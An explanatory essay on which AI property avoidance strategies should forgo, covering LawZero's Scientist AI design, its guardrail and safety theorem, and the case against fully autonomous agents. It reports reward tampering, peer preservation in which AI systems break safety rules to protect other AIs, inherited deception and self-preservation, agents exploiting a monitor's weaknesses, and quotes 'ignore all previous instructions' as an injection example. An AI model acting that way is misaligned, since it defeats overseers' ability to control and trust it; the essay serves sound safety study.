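# What exactly to avoid: agency, generality or superhuman capability in AI systems

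## The three properties and what it means to forgo one

Some people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) propose avoidance strategies, which are plans to deal with those risks by not building certain AI systems. The more common approach, alignment, is to build a powerful system and make it act as people intend. An avoidance strategy has to draw a line between the systems developers may build and those they may not.

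Proponents differ on what to avoid. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, would give up AI that has goals. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues would give up fully autonomous AI. K. Eric Drexler would build many narrow services instead of one general system. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and the Superintelligence Statement of 2025 all target superhuman capability. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would forbid only AI that combines autonomy, generality and superhuman skill.

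In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between avoiding, handling and solving the problem. Humanity "avoids" it by building no superintelligent AI agents, "handles" it by building them and keeping control but without being able to safely use their main abilities, and "solves" it if it can also use those abilities safely. Avoiding the problem need not mean giving up the benefits of such agents. Carlsmith lists possible substitutes: AI that is not an agent, agents with narrow or uneven skills, and fast agents only somewhat better than humans. Each substitute removes one property of a superintelligent AI agent. Anyone who wants to avoid such agents therefore has to decide which property to remove, and that decision largely determines what the strategy permits.

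### Agency, generality and superhuman capability

Agency is acting in pursuit of goals. A Waymo self-driving car has agency because it picks a route, steers around obstacles and balances speed against comfort on the way to a destination. A plain classifier, such as a program that learns to label photographs, is not an agent. It outputs the most likely label, and nothing in its design favours one label over another.

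Generality is competence across many kinds of tasks, including tasks the system's developers did not specifically train it for. ChatGPT-3.5 could translate, give advice and write code, whereas AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, can only play Go.

Superhuman capability is performance above that of the best human experts, and the term means little without a stated domain. AlphaFold has it in one domain, predicting the shapes of proteins. A small language model (a program that learns to predict text) isn't superhuman at any of the tasks people would use it for. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) similarly distinguishes breadth (versatility) from depth (proficiency).

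A ban on "superhuman AI" could cover products already on sale or only systems that nobody has built, depending on which domains it considers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) reserves the word "superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks, which excludes AlphaFold and AlphaGo. It also says such a system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. Yet it describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, citing an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow and nearly a thousand flaws that AI found in the Linux operating system.

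### The two halves of agency

A developer can limit one part of agency and leave the rest alone. Researchers at LawZero, the organisation where Bengio is developing a non-agentic system named the Scientist AI, have taken the concept apart with this in mind. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, rest agency on three pillars:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
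- Goal-directedness is the capacity to have preferences about outcomes and to choose outputs that favour the preferred ones.
- Intelligence is skill at learning, remembering and reasoning.

Each pillar comes in degrees, and a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three. LawZero starts from the premise that removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk. A highly intelligent system with strong goals can't affect the world if it has no affordances, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to steer the world toward any particular outcome.

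Their test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine passes because it ranks winning above losing. A classifier trained only to put high probability on the right label fails, but it would pass if its training gave one class double weight. A cancer-screening program whose designers treat a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm would also pass, and hardly anyone wants to outlaw that program, so anyone who wants to prohibit goal-directed systems has to specify how much goal-directedness is too much.

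Autonomy, by contrast, concerns the relation between a system and the people overseeing it. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it from level 0, where the system acts only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates, to level 5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. Their account has three other dimensions, which are efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They put Waymo at level 4 for autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 at level 2. ChatGPT-3.5 also gets a 2 for efficacy, although it could only produce text, because text influences what people think and do. So even a system that only answers questions has an affordance, and LawZero's case of a system with none is an idealisation.

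A system can be goal-directed with little autonomy, or autonomous with little goal-directedness. A chess engine that suggests moves to a human player has a goal and almost no autonomy. Software that sorts a company's incoming documents overnight, unsupervised, has some autonomy and may have no preference about where any document ends up. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) separates the two by asking who sets the goal and who picks the means. In its experiments, people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts to make money. Participants held the human more responsible when the human had chosen both the goal and the method, and held the AI more responsible when it chose the method itself. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. This is evidence about how people assign blame, not direct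 evidence about danger, but it suggests that the public may react to autonomy before it reacts to goals.

Whether a ban on "agents" would cover AlphaGo depends on which half of agency the drafters meant. AlphaGo is goal-directed by LawZero's test, since it plays to win. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it level 3 for autonomy because nobody approves its moves. Aguirre, in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), classes it as capable but narrow and very controllable, and does not mark it as autonomous.

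LawZero's framework also counts intelligence as part of agency, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's counts generality. If agency includes the other properties by definition, a system can't have agency and lack one of them, so agency here means only goal-directedness and autonomy.

### Counting the types

If we treat agency, generality and superhuman capability as properties that a system either has or lacks, there are eight types of system. "Superhuman" here means better than the best human experts at most of what the system does, so the word can apply to a Go program as well as to a general system.

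| Agency | Generality | Superhuman | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | a spam filter |
| yes | no | no | a bot that bids in auctions |
| no | yes | no | a small language model |
| no | no | yes | AlphaFold |
| yes | yes | no | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a browser and other tools |
| yes | no | yes | AlphaGo, on the view that playing to win is agency |
| no | yes | yes | the Scientist AI, as LawZero intends it |
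| yes | yes | yes | a superintelligent agent |

Forgoing one property rules out the four rows with a "yes" in that column. Forgoing each of the three properties rules out seven rows and leaves only the spam filter. Forgoing only the combination of all three rules out just the last row. A ban on superintelligence, meaning generality and superhuman capability together, rules out the last two rows, whether or not the system is an agent.

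It also matters how close the permitted systems are to the forbidden ones. A permitted type is "at the edge" if changing a single "no" to a "yes" would make it forbidden.

| Rule | Types forbidden | Types permitted | Permitted types at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgo one property | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Forgo one pair of properties in combination | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Forgo only the full combination | 1 | 7 | 3 |
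| Forgo all three properties | 7 | 1 | 1 |

When a rule forgoes one property, every permitted type of AI is one property away from breaking it. When a rule forgoes only the full combination, this is true of just the three types that already have two properties. In one respect, this favours forgoing only the combination, because that rule permits all three of the kinds of AI that Aguirre names as least problematic (the auction bot, the small language model and AlphaGo), while each single-property rule forbids at least one of them.

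But the single-property rule gives an inspector only one thing to look for. Under the combination rule, an inspector has to watch for whichever property a system lacks, which may be agency in one system, breadth in another and superhuman skill in a third. Developers are also likely to build many systems with two of the properties, one short of breaking the rule, because, as Aguirre notes, these systems have wider uses, though also higher risks.

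The fractions also don't measure safety, because they depend on how the properties are counted. Splitting agency into its two halves gives four properties and sixteen types. Forgoing one property still forbids half of them and leaves all eight permitted types at the edge, one property away from a forbidden type. Forgoing only the full combination now leaves four of the fifteen permitted types at the edge, rather than three of seven, so this rule appears to leave more room even though the machines haven't changed.

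### Properties that come in degrees and rise together

Real systems have each of these properties to some degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use six levels on each of four dimensions, which gives 1,296 possible profiles, compared with the eight rows in the table above. Any limit on a property has to be set at some level, and developers can build right up to it.

The properties also tend to increase together, so a developer may make the "one change" unintentionally while working on something else. The evidence is strongest for breadth and depth. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models on twelve tests. The average correlation between any two tests was 0.73, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that one number per model predicts most of its scores, though some models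 specialise. Many Claude models, for example, were stronger at coding than at mathematics or vision. These findings all concern general-purpose models. AlphaFold shows that a team can achieve depth without breadth if it sets out to, so the correlation is mainly a problem for developers who want to make a narrow system from a language model.

Whether goals grow with capability is more contested. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently. Inconsistent cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used a harder test, in which a coherent model should favour stronger versions of a statement more than weaker ones. Size mattered less than reasoning and did not reliably help. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% and the larger GPT-5.4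 scored 58.6%.

Giving consistent answers is, in any case, different from having goals that drive behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a gap between the two in a range of recent models, though it did not test the newest ones because of cost. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities when a task calls for them, and found that most do not use them fully.

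These results give little support to the idea that goals simply appear as models get larger, but they are less reassuring about what developers will do on purpose. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes how training increasingly instills coherence directly, partly through long tasks full of setbacks in which a model must decide whether to persist, ask for help or look for a shortcut. Companies want agents that finish their tasks, and training for that is likely to increase goal-directedness along with skill.

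### Five questions for any line

In *AI red lines* (2025), Stuart Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council set three conditions for prohibiting an AI behaviour: people can define and measure it, it is obviously unacceptable, and the rule applies everywhere. Their examples included self-replication and breaking into computers. Prohibiting a property is hard to justify under the second condition, since few people find breadth or skill unacceptable in itself, so a proposal to forgo one has to argue that the benefits outweigh the losses. *AI red lines: a research agenda* (2025), from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, adds the problems of verification, legal wording and agreement between rivals. These concerns lead to five questions about avoidance strategies.

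1. Can drafters define the line? Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that computer scientists have used "agent" in disparate ways since the 1970s. OpenAI's definition turns on completing tasks independently, Anthropic's on a model directing its own processes and tools. Generality has a similar weakness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever makes the claim picks the set. Under a ban, a company would have every reason to pick tasks that make its system look narrow.

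2. Can inspectors check compliance? Russell and colleagues distinguish controls before deployment, such as licensing and certification, from penalties after a breach, and they doubt that penalties alone suffice where the stakes are high. For an avoidance strategy the breach is the existence of the system, so most of the checking has to happen before or during training. Outsiders can count chips in a data centre. They have a much harder time finding a preference inside a neural network.

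3. Does the property stay absent as the others grow? Training is one way in. Another is scaffolding, the ordinary software around a model that feeds it inputs and runs its outputs. LawZero's researchers accept that a model trained only to predict text can easily acquire goals this way, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the profile of one and the same model can vary hugely with the tools people attach to it.

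4. What do people lose? Carlsmith's name for safety without the main benefits of superintelligence is "costly non-failure", an outcome he would accept if necessary. The benefits he cares about most are help with making later AI systems safe, so a strategy that gives them up may be harder to sustain. A line can also come too early. The CeSIA agenda concedes that banning models at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would probably have been a mistake.

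5. Who must comply? Russell and colleagues spread responsibility across developers, deployers and end users, but the mix depends on the property. If a property comes only from very expensive training, the rule binds a few companies and the governments that oversee them. If anyone can add it with scaffolding to a model they have already downloaded, the rule has to reach everyone who has the model.

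## Forgoing goals: Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio would forgo goal-directedness, limit affordances, and keep generality and superhuman capability. He is trying to build such a system, the Scientist AI, at LawZero. It is meant to estimate how likely statements are to be true, with no preference about which of them come true. People could ask it whether a drug will treat a disease or whether a program poses a security risk, without worrying that a goal of its own had biased the answer.

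### The case against goal-directed agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to how companies train AI. Developers first train a model to continue human-written text. They then often apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs with a reward signal and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Either stage can leave a model with goals that nobody chose.

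Training an AI system with rewards can go wrong even when its designers are careful. They can't list in advance everything they would object to, so the reward has loopholes, and a more capable system is better at finding them. Even a flawless reward may teach the wrong goal, if that goal produces the intended behaviour throughout training and safety testing and different behaviour only after release. And a system that does maximise reward can get more of it by taking control of whatever issues the reward than by doing its task. Bengio and colleagues note that, where this is feasible, the optimal strategy is to tamper with the reward and then stay in operation to keep collecting it. One leading developer has already observed a model attempting such tampering, without success.

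Imitation is the other source of unwanted goals. People protect themselves, deceive each other and seek power, and a model that learns to continue their writing may learn to do the same. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this may explain "peer preservation", in which AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems. A badly chosen reward for the user's task doesn't obviously explain this behaviour, because it serves no goal the user has set.

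Superhuman capability makes this worse. An AI system can run many copies of itself and pass information between them far faster than people can talk, so even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous in it. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how likely a catastrophe is, but they argue from the precautionary principle that the possibility of severe harm is reason enough to hold back, even when its probability is unknown.

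To recommend forgoing goals, Bengio and his coauthors also need to show that AI can provide much of its benefit without having them. Their main example is science. Choosing a good experiment requires predictions about what each possible experiment would reveal, and a system can make those predictions without preferring any result. It can also predict what agents will do without being an agent itself. They foresee three uses for the Scientist AI: speeding up research, checking the actions of AI agents before those agents carry them out, and helping people work out how to build superintelligence more safely. Two of these uses assume that someone will build agents or superintelligence anyway, so the proposal is partly a plan for reducing the risks of systems they advise against building.

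### Separating claims from facts

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design in detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, beginning with the training data. A record may state something as fact only if it is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven result. Everything else is rewritten as a "communication act", which records who said it, where and when. They call this rewriting contextualisation.

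Contextualisation is meant to turn unreliable text into reliable data. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those claims would become more likely to call the Earth flat. A model trained on contextualised records would learn more about the people who make the claim, but would not necessarily become more likely to agree with them.

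Contextualisation should also discourage imitation, because a threat or a lie enters the data as evidence about the person who made it rather than as an example of how to write. Similarly, if a document contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the system receives a record that someone wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection against hostile instructions, though not against someone who corrupts the contextualisation process itself.

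Most text records what people say, so a model could become very good at predicting who says what without learning what is true. The design therefore includes latent variables, unobserved quantities that help explain observed ones. Whenever a record states that someone wrote X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, alongside others such as a motive for lying. One fact can explain what many independent sources wrote, so Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour explanations that rest on facts.

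This is an assumption that could fail. Inside the model, "X is true" might gradually come to mean something like "informed people would accept X", and the two would agree on most of the training data. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might prove hard, Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, named this kind of drift. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to report what it has learned instead of what a person would say.) He thinks drift is unlikely but can't rule it out, and he suggests testing for it. The contextualisation procedure is also unfinished, since the 2026 design specifies what it must achieve but not the algorithm.

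### The Predictor

The system's central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

The training target is a Bayesian posterior. To compute one, a statistician gives every candidate theory a starting probability, the prior, then raises or lowers it according to how well the theory explains the data. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working. Its manufacturer would announce success 90% of the time if the drug works and 60% of the time if it doesn't, so an announcement raises the probability only to about 27%. If the same announcement came instead from an independent laboratory that reports success for 90% of working drugs and 10% of useless ones, it would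 raise the probability from 20% to about 69%. The Predictor therefore needs a record of who made a claim to calculate how much the claim should change the probability.

Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because the prior and the data fully determine its answers. It can be wrong if the data are sparse or the prior is bad, but it has no separate policy about what to report. It also has no drive to find out more. If two theories fit the data equally well, the posterior averages their predictions, whereas a human scientist would want to run an experiment.

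Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly for every statement language can express, so the Predictor approximates it. It can answer at once, or it can use an Explainer, a model that proposes intermediate statements such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor then estimates the probability of each step and combines the results. A misleading argument does little damage if the Predictor assigns its steps low probabilities, so the Predictor needs to be trustworthy but the Explainer doesn't. LawZero would train the Predictor from random weights instead of starting with an existing language model.

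### Training that ignores consequences

A system can be accurate and still have goals. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast the team's World Cup performance. He can ensure his forecast is accurate by predicting defeat and then playing badly. An AI system rewarded in training for forecasts that came true after release would have the same incentive to influence events.

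LawZero proposes consequence invariance, a rule that nothing in training may depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. Training compares the Predictor's probabilities with a fixed body of data. It can't reward an answer because of what happened after someone acted on it, or because of what a simulation suggests would happen. Developers also can't choose between saved versions of the Predictor by seeing which does best in use. They may record what happened after deployment and add it to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

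This requirement would draw a strict line between permitted and forbidden systems. It excludes every chatbot that a company has trained on users' approval, because approval is a consequence of the answer. It would even exclude a model trained without reinforcement learning if the company released two versions and kept the more popular one. An inspector could look for forbidden signals in the training code and in the company's records of how it chose the final version. Testing the finished product is less promising, since Bengio and colleagues say their mathematical version of the requirement is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour alone.

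The Predictor's training ignores the consequences of its answers, but it still learns to predict them by answering questions of the form "if the system were to output this number, what would happen?" Suppose people ask it for the probability of a run on a bank. If the published figure is low, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 5%. If it is high, they panic and the true chance is 95%. Either 5% or 95% would prove accurate once published, so a system with a goal could choose whichever served that goal. In LawZero's design, the scaffolding chooses the answer using a written rule that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the answer that commits least about the future. The later design also permits a rule that prefers the safer answer.

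Under the formal definition of consequence invariance, if possible futures that were equally likely at the outset are relabelled, a Predictor with no preference among them should give correspondingly relabelled answers. Bengio and colleagues consider a marker that moves left or right along a number line, with the published forecast influencing each step. To hold the marker at +5, a Predictor would have to push right from everywhere below 5 and left from everywhere above it. Invariance forbids this, because any push to the right at +3 requires an equal push to the left at −3. But a Predictor could still hold the marker at 0, since pushing towards the centre from both sides is symmetrical. The requirement therefore rules out many kinds of steering but not all, and Bengio and colleagues haven't worked out how much protection it gives in realistic cases.

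### The guardrail

Refusals come from the scaffolding, not the Predictor itself. The scaffolding first obtains the Predictor's answer to a question. Before releasing it, the scaffolding queries the Predictor for the probability of a designated harm if it releases the answer and if it abstains. If releasing the answer raises the risk too much, the user gets a symbol that means "no prediction".

The rule measures risk in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p divided by (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. Say harm has probability 0.001 if the system abstains and 0.01 if it answers:

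- log-odds if it answers: ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −4.60
- log-odds if it abstains: ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −6.91
- excess log-odds: −4.60 − (−6.91) ≈ 2.3

The scaffolding withholds the answer if the threshold is 2 and releases it if the threshold is 3. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm. If the risk without an answer were again 0.001, the excess would be about 6.1, and the system would abstain under either threshold.

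Log-odds make the rule sensitive to small risks that grow by a large factor. An answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to one in 100,000 also scores 2.3, while one that raises it from 50% to 55% scores only 0.2, even though it adds far more expected harm. That may suit catastrophes, which should start out very improbable, but it works less well for common harms, and a designer who cared about both would need a different threshold for each.

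Small increases can also add up. Suppose the threshold is an increase of 0.2 in the log-odds of harm, and the system gives fifty answers that each raise the log-odds by 0.1. Every answer passes, but if the increases simply add together, a harm that starts with a probability of 0.1% ends at about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the deployment as a whole and say that anyone who builds the system must establish how the risks of individual answers combine. The rule also treats silence as safe, which it may not be when a doctor needs an answer for a patient in an emergency.

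People first have to specify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition without loopholes that a powerful system could find would arguably solve alignment on its own. They think the guardrail can work with an imperfect definition, because the Predictor isn't trained to look for loopholes.

### What the safety theorem proves

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. If those estimates were too low in the cases that mattered, the guardrail would let harmful answers through. The safety theorem, which LawZero published in June 2026, puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, it raises the log-odds of a designated harm by more than the limit for the whole deployment.

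The theorem sorts possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, a number that measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. Within each band it compares Predictors that are about equally inaccurate. One quantity, R, is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are random. Another, C, limits how many times larger training can make that share within a band. At every step of training,

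probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one random Predictor in a trillion were dangerous within any band, and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines, because a share that is no more than C × R in each band is no more than C × R overall. The theorem is sound, but it offers little reassurance unless R and C are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove.

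Their argument about R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They imagine a Predictor acting as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users severely, it might have to misjudge 100 risky messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band independently made any given error, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10 to the power −20,000. Bengio makes a similar calculation for the game of Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes 100 moves, random play finds a winning line with probability 10 to the power −200.

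Real errors are rarely independent, though. A Predictor that misclassified emotional dependence as friendship could misjudge most of those 10,000 messages because of that one error. Bengio and colleagues say the figure is only illustrative and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They count systematic misunderstandings among the errors that have to be rare, and they acknowledge that their estimate of rarity could fail if harmful errors had little effect on the loss. So R may well be small, but the chatbot calculation is weak evidence of how small it is.

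The argument about C is more persuasive. Winning strategies at Go are also extremely rare, and AlphaGo found them because its training included the results of games. Consequence-invariant training contains no such signal about harm, so dangerous Predictors could become more common only if they happened to correlate with something training rewards, such as coherence. Such correlations are possible, and the theorem assumes only that C is finite, so C could be too large for the limit to be meaningful.

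Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. They also offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it becomes safe in the limit if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place. This result gives no assurance about a Predictor that has only partly converged.

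The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude three other dangers that matter a great deal in practice:

- misuse by people who put honest predictions to harmful ends
- honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power
- agentic systems that someone builds on top of the Predictor

The analysis also excludes hostile queries, rigged training data, and interactions between Predictors. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so a Predictor that approves a poisonous new chemical doesn't count as dangerous if the data contain no hint that the chemical is poisonous.

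LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as showing no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Under the stated assumptions, that is a fair description of training, where the same target serves both. It doesn't extend to use, because a stricter guardrail withholds more answers, including accurate ones that people need.

### Whether a predictor is already an agent

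Critics of the Scientist AI object that the distinction between predicting and acting is less sharp than LawZero suggests. A developer could train a program to classify chess moves by quality, and it would apparently have no goals. But if someone plays whichever move it rates highest, it becomes a chess player. The program hasn't changed, only what people call its outputs: "moves" instead of "classifications". Likewise, a language model can be described as a text predictor or as an agent, so a system isn't safe just because one description of it leaves out goals.

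Defenders of the approach reply that agency depends on how far training selects outputs for their consequences. A system at one extreme takes many actions every second for years while training rewards it according to a company's share price. If it becomes competent, it is almost certainly a powerful agent, because training has shaped it to push the world in one direction. Today's language models fall in between, since their reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, but over shorter tasks with looser ties to the outside world. Systems whose training scores only the output itself are at the other extreme. Such training could still produce agents, but the defenders see much less reason to expect it.

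On this view, the chess classifier may or may not be an agent that aims to win, depending partly on how it is trained. Training it on the results of games it has played selects for winning much more directly than training it on labels from human annotators. If the owner decided to reject every aggressive move, an agent that aims to win would have reason to make aggressive moves look cautious. A classifier that only aims at accuracy would still give the same ratings, because its ratings don't depend on what people do with them.

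This answers the strongest version of the objection, that a predictor is as much an agent as anything else once someone acts on its outputs. But it shows only that some training methods produce less agency than others. A powerful enough predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself and its situation. Any systematic gap between its model of the world and reality could then work much like a persistent goal. Some critics who like the general direction expect the safeguards to fail at superhuman levels of capability, where LawZero needs them most.

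A less agentic method may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and if extra computing power itself makes agents more likely, the safer method could lose its advantage. Suppose one method carries a tenth of the risk per unit of computation but needs twenty times as much computation. If risk grows in proportion to computation, that method is twice as dangerous overall. Methods should therefore be compared when they can do the same job, such as finding a cure for a disease, rather than when they use the same amount of computing power.

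In an extreme case, a developer could keep picking network weights at random until one network happened to predict well. No training signal would favour any goal, but the critics doubt that anyone would consider this method safer. LawZero's theorem depends on almost exactly this case, because R is the share of dangerous Predictors among random networks with similar losses. If the critics are right to distrust random search, R isn't small and the theorem gives little assurance of safety.

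In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue, by contrast, that more computation should make the Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, because it should bring the system closer to the single best solution of its training objective. That is plausible for a Predictor already near the posterior, but the critics worry about what happens before it gets that close. Only experiments could show how much agency different methods produce at equal ability.

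### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Someone can easily build an agent around the Predictor. A short program could get fifty possible actions from a language model, use the Predictor to find which is most likely to increase a bank balance by Friday, carry out that action, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues accept that the combined system may be agentic even if the Predictor isn't.

They consider it an advantage that the goal is in ordinary code, where an auditor can read it. They would also let the scaffolding search databases and run other tools to improve an answer, as long as no one trains the Predictor on the effects of doing so. But the code that contains the goal is also easy to change, so whoever controls the scaffolding can replace "increase the balance" with a worse goal and delete the guardrail.

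The safety of the design therefore depends on who has the Predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say that access will need restriction and regulation. They hope a public version could be safe if users could ask only about facts and couldn't ask what an agent would do. The second limit would block questions such as how an expert chemist would make an illegal drug. LawZero could enforce both limits on its own servers, but not on anyone who had a copy of the weights. Companies with a commercial interest in agents would have good reason to want a copy.

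LawZero also intends to use the Predictor to screen the actions of existing AI agents. It would estimate the risk of each proposed action and block the dangerous ones. This is harder than answering questions, because an agent might learn which actions the Predictor misjudges. Bengio says that developers will have to design agents that don't exploit such weaknesses, and that society should decide, ideally through democracy, what counts as harm. *AI Safety* treats the Predictor as one component, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

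### Progress and cost

LawZero has yet to demonstrate a working Scientist AI, and the 2026 paper contains no experiments. In July, Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and hadn't decided what its product would be. Its immediate goal was to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their models. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

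Bengio and colleagues claim that a Predictor could in principle predict as well as an ordinary language model with the same architecture, data and computing power. They argue that contextualisation adds information to the text and removes none, and that the Predictor could reproduce a language model's output by estimating the probability that the text continues with each possible next word. They describe matching a language model's predictive power as a requirement that engineers haven't yet tested.

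Even if they are right, other expenses remain. Someone has to contextualise an enormous body of text, and LawZero can't save money by starting from a model another company has already trained. When running, the guardrail needs at least two estimates of harm on top of each answer, and the Explainer adds more computation whenever the system reasons step by step. LawZero began in 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, and Patriquin reports that it is seeking federal money partly to pay for computing. If LawZero can't keep pace with the leading companies, its guardrail will have to judge agents that understand more than it does, and it will miss some of the harm they could cause even though its estimates are honest.

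## Forgoing full autonomy: the case against fully autonomous agents

The other half of agency is autonomy, which a developer can limit without changing a system's goals. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue for this approach in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). All four worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for building agents. They accept many kinds of agent but oppose those over which people keep no control.

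Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI systems have beliefs and desires in the sense philosophers usually use to explain an agent's actions. So they say little about what a system wants, and rank systems by how much control people have handed over to them.

### The scale of agent levels

Mitchell and colleagues adapted the scale's five levels from the announcement of a Hugging Face software library. The table applies the scale to a program that handles a company's email.

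| Level | What the model does | What people still control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect how the program runs | Everything | Displays a summary of each message |
| Router | Chooses which path the program takes | How each function works | Treats a message as a sale or a complaint |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and its inputs | What functions run | Picks the calendar tool and fills in a date |
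| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and when to stop | What functions exist | Reads, replies and books meetings until the inbox is empty |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing | Writes and runs a program that fetches customer records from another website |

Mitchell and colleagues would stop before the last level. At the first four, developers decide what code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the last level, the system writes and runs its own code, so it can do things its developers never anticipated and may get around their restrictions.

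They reached this position by collecting descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorting the claimed benefits and harms under 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and safety. For some values, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. For instance, an agent that needs less guidance is more helpful but also more likely to replace an employee. For safety, security and privacy, they find that more autonomy only increases the risk. An agent that can pay bills from a bank account can also empty that account, and a criminal who hijacks an agent gains whatever access its owner gave it.

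Errors also accumulate when nobody checks the intermediate steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues give a reasoned survey of possible harms, but they didn't measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause damage, so their claim that risk rises with every level rests on judgement. Their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to defend, because in their appendix they credit it with automating complex processes completely and with potential breakthroughs on climate problems. It is more plausible that the harms outweigh these benefits.

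"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before staff compared different warning systems and found the error. The staff could find it because they had a second source of information and enough time to consult it. Human oversight adds much less safety when the person has neither.

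### Where the line falls

Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents, which they argue against developing, in two ways. Their table describes an agent that creates and executes new code, and their text adds that it does so beyond constraints that people set in advance. Most coding agents write programs and run them to test them, so the table's definition would rule them out. The text's definition would allow them if their developers confined them well enough, but it doesn't specify how much confinement is enough.

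The scale also ranks systems by who wrote the code rather than by what the code can do. A model that writes a script to add up a column of figures on an offline computer is at the top, one level above a model that approves million-dollar loans using functions its developers wrote. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy, which depends on whether a system does consequential tasks without significant oversight, would reverse that order.

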